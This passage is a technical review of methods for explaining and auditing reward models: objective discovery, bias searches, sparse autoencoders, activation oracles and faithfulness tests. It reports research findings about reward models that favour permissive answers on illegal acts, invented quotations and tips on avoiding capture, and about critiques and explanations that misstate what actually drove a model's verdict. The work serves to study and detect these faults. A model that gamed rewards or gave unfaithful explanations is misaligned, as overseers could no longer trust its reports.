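Obj-Disco was the only method whose Model-Fit exceeded 90% in every setting. The settings included two policy models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B), two reinforcement learning algorithms and four prompt datasets. In some settings, the target reward was an existing open reward model. In others, it was a known sum of three objectives scored by an LLM judge, such as thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language for summaries. The settings with a known sum should be easier, because the right answer has exactly the form that Obj-Disco searches for.

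This test is demanding in one respect, because a list of phrases that merely sound right would probably not train a policy to earn a high target reward. But the ratio can't show that the list contains nine-tenths of what the reward favours, although a reader could easily take that from the paper's abstract, which describes the result as capturing over 90% of "reward behavior".

Suppose the search in the bulls example had stopped after round 1. A policy trained on detail alone has no reason to prefer A to B, so it gives each half the time and gets an average reward of (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5. A policy trained on the target reward always gives A and gets 7. Model-Fit is therefore 6.5 / 7, or 93%, even though the list omits one of the two objectives, the one that teaches the policy to agree with people's mistakes.

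The ratio also depends on where the reward's zero is. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which responses the reward favours, but it raises Model-Fit in this example from 93% to 16.5 / 17, or 97%. Subtracting 6 lowers it to 0.5 / 1, or 50%. A more informative figure would be the share of the improvement over the starting policy that the list accounts for. If the starting policy picked the four responses equally often, its average reward would be 3.5, and the list would account for 3 of the 3.5 points gained in training, or 86%. That figure stays the same when the zero moves, but it would not reveal the missing objective either.

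Model-Fit can also exceed 100%, which Chen and colleagues don't count against a list. Two policies can earn the same reward through different behaviour, so the researchers also asked people to compare responses. People chose responses from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's list as most similar to the original policy's more often than they chose responses from the alternatives.

### Finding a misaligned objective

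In a separate case study, Chen and colleagues tested whether Obj-Disco finds misaligned objectives. They trained Qwen3-4B on prompts from a harmlessness dataset, using an open reward model that had been trained to favour helpful responses. Such a reward can encourage a policy to help with requests it should refuse. They then ran each method 34 times, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the resulting list contained a misaligned objective.

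| Method | Trials with a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Obj-Disco's selection from a fixed list of 15 objectives | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with random prompts in place of the worst explained | 32.4% |
| Obj-Disco's selection from a fixed list of 3 objectives | 23.5% |
| Candidates picked at random, then put through the two checks | 20.6% |
| Zero-shot: one request for a complete list | 0% |

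The zero-shot method also gave the proposing model 25 prompts with the responses from every checkpoint. One of its lists contained "Enhance factual accuracy and informative detail" and "Improve response coherence and relevance to prompts", which sound like the reward's intended purpose. The zero-shot method missed the misaligned objective every time, yet its lists sometimes came close to Obj-Disco's score in the Model-Fit experiments. The two results come from different reward models, but they suggest that a method can produce lists with a good Model-Fit and still miss a misaligned objective.

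The advantage over the fixed list of 15 is much less certain. A gap this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the methods were equally good (p = 0.33). The fixed list also differed less from Obj-Disco's approach than its description suggests. The main text calls it manually curated, but according to the appendix, a language model proposed the objectives from samples of the policy's responses and a program filtered them with the same two checks. Some of its entries already described misbehaviour, such as "Amplify normalization of controversial or offensive content". The experiment therefore doesn't show how Obj-Disco would compare with a list that experts wrote in advance. It gives somewhat better evidence for choosing the worst-explained prompts, since using random prompts instead reduced the success rate to 32.4% (p = 0.051).

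The judge had instructions to be conservative and to treat "increase response length" as harmless, so a list that exposed only a preference for long answers did not count as a success. Chen and colleagues also read responses from the final checkpoint to confirm that they showed the misaligned behaviours.

A developer who ran Obj-Disco once would still have missed the problem in 14 of the 34 trials. If the trials are independent, three runs would all miss it only about 7% of the time (0.412³), so repeating the search is worthwhile. The developer would then have to reconcile the lists. One published trial found that the policy was becoming more permissive about illegal acts. The list from another included "Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", with a weight of 0.03, and "Amplify biased and prejudiced language usage", with a weight of 0.10. The two findings about illegal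 acts could both be true, since a policy can discuss a crime more freely while endorsing it less often, but the two lists give a reader different impressions of the same reward.

The misaligned objectives in these examples have small weights, between 0.08 and 0.11, while the weights for detail and informativeness go up to 0.71. Someone who read only the top of the list would miss the misaligned ones. A small weight doesn't mean the behaviour is rare or minor, because the weight depends on how the judge uses its scale and on what else is on the list.

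### How the list depends on the prompts

Chen and colleagues ran Obj-Disco on a single reward model, DeBERTaV3, with four sets of prompts. For conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the objectives concerned factual accuracy and less speculation on sensitive topics. For Reddit posts to summarise, they concerned coherence and concision. For maths and logic prompts, they concerned step-by-step reasoning, and for a broad set of forum questions, they concerned recommendations about flavours and ingredients. Since only the prompts changed, each list describes how the model scores one kind of conversation. A developer who wants to know how a reward model treats medical questions has to include medical questions among the prompts.

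The same problem applies to responses, because Obj-Disco fits its weights to text that the policy wrote during training. It can confuse features that occur together in that text, like phone reception and accident records in the route-planning example. Training a new policy on the list is a partial safeguard, because a policy that learned the wrong feature might get less reward. If the two features still occur together in the new policy's responses, the test can't distinguish them.

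They also compared three reward models on the same prompts, with three trials each. A policy trained on a Skywork reward model with 3 billion parameters learned to refuse harmful requests, and one trained on the 1-billion version learned to hedge and add disclaimers. This is useful when choosing between them, but three trials are few for a method whose lists vary so much from run to run. The weights are also hard to compare between reward models, because doubling all of a model's scores would double its weights without changing how it ranks responses. For example, the 3-billion model's list gave coherence a weight of 1.20, larger than any weight on the other two lists, but this may only reflect the scale of its scores.

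Choosing the number of objectives takes some judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest adding objectives until the error stops falling noticeably or a new phrase repeats an old one. In a test where the true reward had three objectives, they asked for five. The first three closely matched the true ones, and the last two were narrower versions of them.

### Searching only for faults

Wang and colleagues, who found the preference for triple spaces, use a program to look for biases rather than to account for the whole reward. A bias here is an attribute that raises the reward model's score but that a trusted judge does not favour. The program counts an attribute as a candidate bias if adding it to responses raises the reward on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, chooses the rewritten version less than half the time.

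The search starts from 20 handwritten topics, such as Python debugging, political opinions and help with unethical behaviour. Six small and medium-sized language models respond to prompts on each topic, and the reward model scores the responses. A language model then reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and suggests what distinguishes them. The program reverses the scores before showing them, so the responses with the highest reward appear to be the worst and the language model looks for flaws in them.

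The program starts with 64 suggested attributes per topic. It tests each one by having a language model add it to existing responses while changing as little else as possible. It drops attributes that don't raise the reward model's score or that the judge rates favourably. Of the rest, it keeps those with the best combination of the two results. The language model then writes four variations on each remaining attribute, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds of testing, at most ten attributes per topic remain.

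The final validation uses fresh test prompts, and three different rewriting models to guard against unrequested changes. An attribute passes only if its effect is significant with at least two of the three rewriting models, for both the reward model and the judge. The significance threshold is 0.01 after correction for the number of candidates. The main search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of the candidates passed.

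The 17 candidates were far more specific than "helpfulness" or "clarity". They included ending with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search and reporting its findings, and quoting a named official without a citation. In one test of the last attribute, a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll. The model originally responded that it could not provide such information, and the rewritten response added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Another candidate was responding to requests about unethical behaviour by mentioning the mistakes that usually get people caught, sometimes right after a refusal.

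Whether an attribute is a fault depends on the judge. One candidate attribute was suggesting that users distressed by a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional, which some people would consider good advice. The program would also discard an attribute that people dislike if Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured it.

To test whether the search misses obvious biases, Wang and colleagues added artificial ones to a reward model. They raised the reward for responses that began with a word like "Sure", used section headings or contained lists, and added random noise. The language model could still suggest the right attribute when the noise was much stronger than the bias. The share of responses with the attribute mattered more than the noise, and detection became less reliable when nearly all or nearly none had it. With only ten attempts per condition, the exact rates are uncertain.

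That result helps explain why repeated rounds are useful. None of the original responses had triple spaces, so the first round of suggestions was very unlikely to include them. When every version of the search tested 320 attributes, five rounds did better than three, and three better than one. Wang and colleagues treat this ranking as tentative because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced attributes that passed.

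Wang and colleagues' method and Obj-Disco can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same attribute without either being wrong. If a policy never writes triple spaces, the reward for them has no effect on its training, and Obj-Disco will not list them. Wang and colleagues note that, for this reason, a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. But they point out that it is hard to predict which unusual behaviours will appear during training. Obj-Disco is better suited to explaining a past training run, and their method to checking a reward model before anyone uses it. They have so far applied their method only to the Skywork-V2 family of reward models, mainly because of the cost of the judge.

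### Describing the preference data

A developer can also describe the human choices before training a reward model on them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Findeis and colleagues, looks for a short list of written principles, called a constitution, that would lead a language model to make the same choices as the people did. If p₀ is the set of original choices and p(c) is the set of choices that the language model makes when it follows constitution c, the aim is to find

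the c with at most n principles that maximises agreement between p(c) and p₀

Agreement is the percentage of comparisons in which the two choices match. A language model first suggests principles that would explain the choices in the data. A second model turns each suggestion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. It then tests the remaining principles on the comparisons and adds those that do well to the constitution.

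Agreement with people's choices can overstate how much a constitution explains, because a language model would already make many of the same choices using its own standard for a good answer. If it matched 70 of 100 choices without a constitution and 75 with one, the constitution would add only five matches. A constitution also has no weights, so if it contains both "prefer concise answers" and "prefer thorough answers", the language model has to weigh them itself in each case.

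*What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson (2025) also aims to describe preference data in interpretable terms. Wang and colleagues group it with work that uses features found by sparse autoencoders. They also searched such features for undesirable ones that raise the reward, but had less success than with their language-model search.

### From the data to the reward

A description of the data can reveal problems in the annotators' choices. If they consistently preferred flattering answers, the description would include a principle such as "choose the answer that praises the user", and the developer could correct the data before training a reward model. A reward model that fits the data well will also tend to follow the main principles on similar prompts.

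But the reward model may have learned a different rule that makes most of the same choices. Suppose annotators compared 100 pairs of answers and always chose the more accurate one, which was also the longer one in 90 pairs. The principle "choose the more accurate answer" agrees with 100% of their choices and "choose the longer answer" agrees with 90%, so accuracy describes the data better. A reward model that learned only length would still predict 90 of the 100 choices, which most developers would consider very good. The accuracy principle would then describe the annotators' choices correctly but not what the reward model had learned.

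High agreement could also make the developer more confident about a case that the data never covered. Suppose every comparison in the self-driving car example involves a person with a dog. A correct principle is then "prefer the drive that stops for a person with a dog". A language model that applies this principle to a stray dog would probably still choose to stop, because it has learned that people don't want cars to hit dogs, but a network that learned "both together" would not.

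A reward model also depends on the language model it is built on, not just on its preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found different leanings in reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, which a description of the preferences could not reveal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study how biases vary with the underlying language model. Three of its five reward models went through the same Skywork training process but started from different language models.

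Comparing a description of the data with a description of the reward would help to find the source of a fault. If flattery appears in both, the annotators' choices are the likely source. If it appears only in the description of the reward, the developer should examine the underlying language model, or look for something in the data that tends to occur with flattery. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would not be a sensible response in either case.

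## Explanations produced by or read from the reward model itself

The explainers described so far are separate language models that work from a reward model's inputs and scores. Other explanations come more directly from the reward model. Some reward models write an analysis before giving a verdict. For those that output only a number, researchers can break the network's internal activity into features and have a language model name them. Both approaches use information that a separate explainer lacks, but both can also produce false explanations.

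### Reward models that write before they judge

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique and then gives a verdict on which response is better. Training it requires only comparisons with a recorded human choice. According to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a judgement usually earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches that choice and 0 otherwise. An algorithm such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several judgements of the same comparison and makes both the critique and the verdict more probable in those with above-average rewards.

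This reward never checks the critique. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show that its expected value is simply the probability of the correct verdict. Let x be the comparison, c a critique and v* the human choice. Written out over every possible critique, that probability is

P(v* | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) P(v* | c, x)

A model that reaches the correct verdict 90% of the time regardless of what it writes in its critiques has an expected reward of 0.9, even if those critiques are irrelevant to the responses. A model that is correct equally often because it writes careful critiques and follows them gets the same expected reward. The last factor depends on x as well as c, because the model can still read both responses when it writes the verdict. It can discuss accuracy in the critique and then choose the longer response.

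A critique can determine the verdict and still misreport its cause. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* separates causal faithfulness, where the decision depends on the text, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text reflects what drove the decision. Suppose a model tends to describe long responses as "more accurate" and always picks the response it has described that way. Swapping in a critique that favours the shorter response would reverse the verdict, so the original critique is causally faithful. But it lacks explanatory faithfulness, because it doesn't mention that length led the model to call the response more accurate.

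### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a correct verdict with an unsound critique "spurious correctness". In their example, a reward model compares two replies to a user who froze during a presentation. It correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its critique gives the bulleted list as the reason. To measure how often this happens, they used HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments. Gemini 3 Pro combined the comments on each comparison into a reference explanation, then checked whether the reward model's critique identified the same deciding factors.

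| Reward model or LLM judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with a mismatched critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and critiques | 76.3% | 29.2% |

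These models differ little in their verdicts but more in their critiques. Lai and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering have fewer mismatches, although the DeepSeek pair shows the opposite. Training on verdicts alone made Qwen3-14B's critiques worse but made little difference to the smaller Qwen3-8B, whose mismatch rate went from 45.8% to 44.6%.

Lai and colleagues also trained the same policy with each of two reward models, RRM-32B and the original Qwen3-14B. The reward rose steadily under both, but the policy's measured quality improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. This suggests that poor critiques can signal a problem with the reward itself, though with only two reward models, some other difference between them may explain the result.

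Wang, Liu and colleagues compared critiques with checklists of human reasons and found a similar decline. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of human reasons that the critiques recovered from 25% to 21%, while training on verdicts and reasons together raised it to 37%. After training on verdicts alone, the share of stated reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it, which would fit these results, but they did not test this by changing the critiques and checking whether the verdicts changed.

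These measurements show whether a critique matches human reasons, but not whether it is faithful to the model's own reasons. In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the expert took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same winner as the expert, but its critique praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters". It gave none of the expert's four reasons, while the larger o3 gave three. If o3-mini did choose based on emoji and headings, its critique was faithful and exposed a fault in its judgment. Training it to list the expert's reasons could hide that fault without removing it.

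Adding reasons to the training improved the verdicts as well as the wording. Qwen3-14B averaged 82.9% accuracy on two benchmarks after training on verdicts and reasons, compared with 76.8% after training on verdicts alone. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model started to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own critiques, which shows that a model can learn to write better reasons without basing its verdicts on them.

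### Checking whether a critique supports its verdict

Sun and colleagues' method, DeCert, scores critiques without a reference explanation. It splits a critique into separate claims and measures whether evidence supports them, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether they are enough to justify the verdict. The overall score is the geometric mean of these three measures, so high scores on two of them can't make up for a very low score on the third.

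The third measurement assumes the worst about anything the critique leaves open. In a made-up case, accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity a weight of 0.4, and each comparison runs from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). A critique establishes that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy but doesn't mention clarity. The least support it can guarantee for A is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.1

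so B could still be better overall even though every claim is true. If the critique also establishes a tie on clarity, the guaranteed support is 0.3, and the verdict for A follows.

Sun and colleagues used these scores to choose training examples, including about 3,000 pairs of judgements in which both verdicts were correct but one critique was better. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, Qwen3-8B scored 76.2% after this training and 73.5% after training on verdicts alone. The critiques also contained fewer unsupported claims. But a critique can argue validly for a verdict and still omit the feature that determined it.

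A list of criteria with weights is a simple rubric. If the reward model marks each criterion separately and a program adds up the weighted marks, the marks alone determine the score, and a reader can check the arithmetic. This removes one source of error but doesn't explain the marks themselves. For example, a model that favours long responses can give them higher marks for accuracy.

### Whether a model mentions what changed its answer

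Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful by inserting a cue into a question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models' explanations omit features that influenced their answers. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, reported a similar problem in models that reason before they answer. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, that study's test considers only cases in which the cue influenced the answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score by mentioning every cue.

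The newer paper's own method also counts the cases in which the cue made no difference. It gives an explanation a reward of 1 or 0 as follows:

| Effect of the cue | Explanation mentions it | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Left the answer the same | 0 | 1 |

One example question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. A program then inserts "secretly" before "stayed late". The explanation should mention "secretly" if the model's answer changes, for example to say that Jordan wanted to take the credit, and leave it out otherwise. GRPO samples 16 explanations for each question and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

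Half of the cues in the data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentions them gets an average reward of only 0.5. The main measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether a cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If the explanations mention half of the cues, Phi-CCT equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of explanations that earn the reward. A value of 0 is then no better than chance, and 0.6 means 80% of the explanations earn the reward.

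The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose Phi-CCT scores started near zero. Training raised the scores to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on single inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". It also helped on sets of questions that the models had not seen, with scores up to 0.691. The gains mostly failed to transfer from one type of cue to the other, except that Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words. That score corresponds to about 59% correct if Llama mentioned half the hints.

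The paper reports the same figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for hints and for a different task, in which a model learns from labelled examples to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a cue changed its answer. One of the two pairs may be a copying error, so the figures for hints should be treated with some caution. Models trained on the yes-or-no task still tended to write generic explanations, such as that the word had no effect. A model can therefore have usable information about what affected its decision but leave it out of its explanation.

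The researchers also labelled which cues were influential before training and did not update those labels afterwards. The trained model may react to the cues differently, so part of the gain could come from its answers shifting towards the old labels. Explanations became shorter too, especially when the model did not mention the cue. This reduces false mentions but may also remove context that a reader would want.

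These experiments involved question answering, not reward models, but the four-way score could be adapted. A program could add "I double-checked this" to one of two responses and check whether the verdict changes. The critique would earn the reward for mentioning the phrase if it had changed the verdict, or for leaving it out if it had not. The models in the study wrote their explanations after answering, whereas a generative reward model writes its critique first. Training the critique could therefore also change the verdict, and the program would have to keep checking which cues matter.

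### Why a reward model may favour plausible reasoning

An ordinary reward model can't replace this kind of test because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, reading an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful. If two language models give the same answer and both write "the contract was signed too late", but only one of them relied on the date, a reward model that takes only the text as input must score both explanations the same. It can reward detailed or persuasive explanations, but faithfulness will improve only if it happens to correlate with those qualities.

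Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute both "faithfulness bias" and length bias to the tension between optimising a substitute for good reasoning and achieving good reasoning. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* similarly argues that MARIO, a 2023 method that rewards explanations for leading an outside judge to the correct answer, favours persuasive justifications and may suppress mentions of the model's own biases. Both arguments are about incentives and don't establish how large the effect is. The second paper also notes that McMillan and colleagues (2025) found that training on human preferences made explanations more faithful in some settings.

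### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

A reward model that outputs only a number can't be asked for a critique, but anyone with access to its weights can record its hidden activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A single one of these numbers often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite them as a combination of more meaningful features, in three steps:

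1. The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths.
2. It keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Call the result z.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild x from z, and training reduces the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version.

Allowing only a few features to be active at once is meant to make each one represent a single recognisable thing. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 times as many features as activations and sets K to 3/64 of the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, that gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active.

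Their method, SARM, builds the reward model around these features. It places the encoder halfway through a language model, discards the later layers and computes the reward as

r = w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M

where M is the number of features. The program learns the weights from human preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It also retrains the layers below the encoder while the encoder stays fixed. Splitting a score into contributions wᵢzᵢ is then exact. The largest version scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model trained in the ordinary way, so this structure need not make the verdicts worse.

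To name the features, Zhang and colleagues collect passages that activate each one and ask GPT-4o to describe what the passages have in common. One feature with a positive weight got the label "Ethical considerations". Its published passages include advice against asking for sensitive information, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which is polite but has little to do with ethics. If the feature responds strongly to such endings, part of what looks like a reward for ethics is a reward for a stock phrase, similar to the reward for "Hope this helps!" that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search found.

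Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust the reward through its features. They multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores for preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. This shows where the feature is active, but not whether "safety" is a better name for it than, say, "polite refusal", because a feature for polite refusals would probably produce the same shift.

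### Labels and signs in SAFER

SARM replaces the reward model with one that is easier to inspect, whereas *SAFER* (2025) examines reward models after they have been trained. Shi, Xie and colleagues trained two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. For each model, they then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network.

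Describing every feature would be expensive, so they first looked for features that differ between preferred and rejected responses. If hᵢ⁺ is the total strength of feature i over the preferred responses and hᵢ⁻ its total over the rejected ones, the score is

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 300 and 100 and C = 100, the score is 200 / 500 = 0.4. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the highest rating. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. That supports the ratings of relevance, but not the wording of the descriptions.

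The top-ranked feature shows why the wording needs a separate check. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score of +0.59 means that it is more active in the preferred responses. The feature probably also responds to answers that discuss such material in order to reject it. If so, the label identifies the topic correctly but misdescribes the attitude towards it, and a reader who combined the label with the sign would wrongly conclude that the reward model favours harmful content.

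As a group, the 32 features seem to track safety. Shi and colleagues used them to pick out 0.5% of the training pairs, roughly 500, and swapped which response counted as preferred. A new 1-billion-parameter reward model trained on the altered data scored 83.1 on safety, down from 92.3, while its score for ordinary chat barely changed. Swapping the same number of random pairs did not lower the safety score. Removing the 4% of pairs ranked lowest using these features raised the safety score to 94.2.

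One way to avoid doubtful labels is to choose the names before training the features. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) assigns one feature to each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). For length, training ties the feature to differences in word count and to deliberately lengthened and shortened rewrites. The method then reduces the reward's dependence on the chosen attributes. This raised average accuracy on all three of the paper's tests of bias, by 6.9 to 18.0 percentage points over five reward models, which is good evidence that the features capture something the rewards rely on. However, the method can't discover attributes that nobody chose in advance.

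### Language models that describe activations

An activation oracle lets people ask questions about a model's activations directly, without the label for every feature that a sparse autoencoder needs. The oracle described in *Activation Oracles* (2025) is a language model whose prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders. At each placeholder, a program adds an activation vector from the model under study to the oracle's own activations. Training tasks include yes-or-no classification, predicting the text before or after the point where the activations came from, and answering questions about the studied model's system prompt (its standing instructions).

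Researchers can check an oracle against facts they already know. The tests in *Activation Oracles* require information that is absent from the input text, so an oracle can't pass by reconstructing that text and commenting on it. This precaution matters for rewards because activations contain a great deal about the response the model is reading. An oracle asked why a response scored highly could reconstruct the response and guess what people would like about it, which would be no better than an outside explainer's guess.

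*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a newer method for training an oracle, based on Qwen3.6-27B, that reads activations from every layer. The oracle trains on 4,500 batches of 64 examples. Of these examples, 37.5% involve modelling the user, 37.5% involve predicting web text, and the rest involve predicting the model's responses or the next step of its reasoning. None of these tasks involves explaining why a network gave a particular score, so questions about a reward would fall outside the oracle's training.

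An oracle's failure to mention a feature isn't good evidence that the feature is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can put into words, and its subtitle refers to "concept-specific blind spots" in fine-tuned oracles. An oracle with a blind spot for flattery might fail to report it in a reward model that depends on it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes giving a measure of confidence with answers. Asking the oracle how sure it is may not be enough, since the paper cites reports that a language model's written confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its activations.

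Planting a preference in a reward model would be a good way to test an oracle that describes the model's reward. A researcher could train one reward model on comparisons that always favour section headings and another on comparisons of the same responses without that pattern. The oracle should report a preference for headings only in the first model. Both models can detect headings, so finding them in the activations wouldn't be enough to show a preference.

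### What each source can get wrong

A feature's label can be wrong even when its activations are measured exactly. Suppose the self-driving car's reward network learned to reward stopping only when a person and a dog are both in the road, and one feature is active exactly then. If the recordings contain only empty roads and people walking dogs, every passage that activates the feature includes a dog, so a language model could reasonably label it "dogs". That label fits all the data but omits what the tester needs to know, which is that the feature also requires a person. Showing the network a stray dog would reveal the mistake, because the feature would stay inactive.

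A generative reward model could make the same mistake in its critique. If it compares a drive that stops for a dog walker with one that doesn't, it might write, "The first car is better because it stopped for the dog." Many people would give that reason, so training the model to match human reasons could reinforce this explanation. A comparison involving a stray dog would again test whether the explanation is true.

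Critiques and labelled features can leave out different things. A generative reward model can draw on the whole prompt and both responses, and its critique can describe a combination of features in one sentence, but ordinary training doesn't make it report what decided the verdict. Labelled features come from the computation itself. In SARM, the score depends only on these features, so any gap in the explanation comes from their labels. SAFER's features only approximate the activations of one layer, and later layers can still change what affects the score. Its explanation may omit a feature that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, or include one that the network detects but doesn't use in the score. Outsiders usually can't examine a commercial reward model's activations, but they may be able to read its critiques.

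A developer who has both a written critique and a breakdown of the score by feature can check one against the other. If the critique credits accuracy but most of the difference in score comes from a feature labelled "long answers", at least one of them is misleading. To help find out which, the developer could lengthen the losing response without adding information, shorten the winning one without removing any, and see how the scores change.

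## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers commonly test an explanation of a reward function in four ways. They can change a response and look at its new score, use the explanation to predict the reward function's choices, rebuild the reward function from its stated objectives, or plant a known objective in a reward function and see whether the explainer finds it. Each test establishes something different, and a false or incomplete explanation can pass any of them.

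| Test | What a pass establishes | What can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward's choices | The stated property tends to go with higher scores in the tested comparisons | A property that only accompanies the real cause |
| Edit the stated property and rescore | This edit to this response moves the score in the expected direction | A property whose edit brings another change with it |
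| Rebuild the reward from the stated objectives | The list accounts for most differences in score among the tested responses | A list that omits a rare but large objective |
| Plant a known objective | The method can find an objective of this kind and strength | A description of what researchers meant to plant, when the network learned something else |

### Predicting the reward's choices

In a prediction test, a person or language model reads the explanation and predicts which response will score higher. A correct prediction doesn't show that the property named in the explanation caused the score. For example, the explanation "recommends salt" led to a correct prediction about the wine stain advice, but removing the salt from the winning advice did not lower its score.

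The predictions can also succeed because the explanation describes what any sensible system would do. The clearest case in Kim and colleagues' classifier tests was reoffending. The language model without tools scored 0.78 at first, but only 0.54, little better than chance, after the researchers removed the number of prior crimes and retrained the classifier. The first score was probably due largely to general knowledge about reoffending. For a reward model, the equivalent would be guessing that accurate answers score higher. To detect this, the test needs comparisons where that guess is wrong, such as an accurate short answer that scores below an inaccurate long one.

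Narrow explanations can also do well on such tests. Kim and colleagues distinguish an explanation's precision (whether its predictions come true) from its generality (how much of the behaviour it covers). "Stopping on an empty road earns nothing" is perfectly precise for the self-driving car's reward, but it leaves out people and dogs. Their test derives its questions from each explanation, so they suggest also testing every explanation on a fixed set of cases.

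### Edits that change too much

An edit test gives better evidence about causes because it changes the stated property and rescores the response. But it is hard to change one property of a text without changing others. He et al. published three pairs of edits as representative examples, and in all three, the edit that added the stated behaviour also changed something else.

| Behaviour to add | What else changed | Reward |
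|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the source of the information | "FM system" became "FM systems", the plural that the question asked for | −1.82 → −0.62 |
| Answers directly before giving context | The response gained a clear statement that cattle cannot fly | 0.30 → 3.03 |
| Asks which type of wave the user means | An odd question about waves on the moon disappeared | −4.16 → −1.69 |

The instructions told the rewriting model not to fix mistakes. Any of these extra changes could account for some or all of the rise in reward.

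A reason can pass both edits even when part of it is false. In another published pair, two responses explain that red and blue make purple. One reason given for the higher score was that the better response "removes unnecessary conversational padding and examples". Adding this behaviour to the other response raised its reward by 0.27, and removing it from the better one lowered its reward by 3.28. But the part about examples was false, because the better response has two in a section headed "Examples". The part about padding was probably enough for the whole reason to pass.

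Rewriting a response can also change its score. *One Bias After Another* reports that reward models score responses higher or lower depending on how closely they resemble the writing of particular language models. Pan and colleagues note that scores can vary substantially when only the surface wording changes. An edit by a language model could therefore change the reward even if the property named in the explanation had no effect.

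### RATE: rewriting each response twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE to deal with these unwanted changes. It estimates how much a reward would change, on average, if one attribute changed and everything else stayed the same.

The naive estimate of an attribute's effect on reward is the average reward of responses that have the attribute minus the average reward of those that don't. It is wrong whenever the two groups differ in other ways that affect reward. If the gloomy responses in a dataset also contain more typos, the naive estimate will count a penalty for typos as a penalty for gloom.

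Rewriting compares two versions of the same response. Let Re(y, w) be a language model's rewrite of response y, with w = 1 to add the attribute and w = 0 to remove it. For a response that has the attribute, the two possible comparisons are:

- single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- RATE: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a response that lacks it, they are:

- single rewrite: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)
- RATE: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

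RATE compares the score of a rewritten response with the score of a rewrite of that rewrite, then averages the differences over all responses. It never uses the score of the original response. If the language model corrects typos whenever it rewrites, both texts in the comparison are free of typos.

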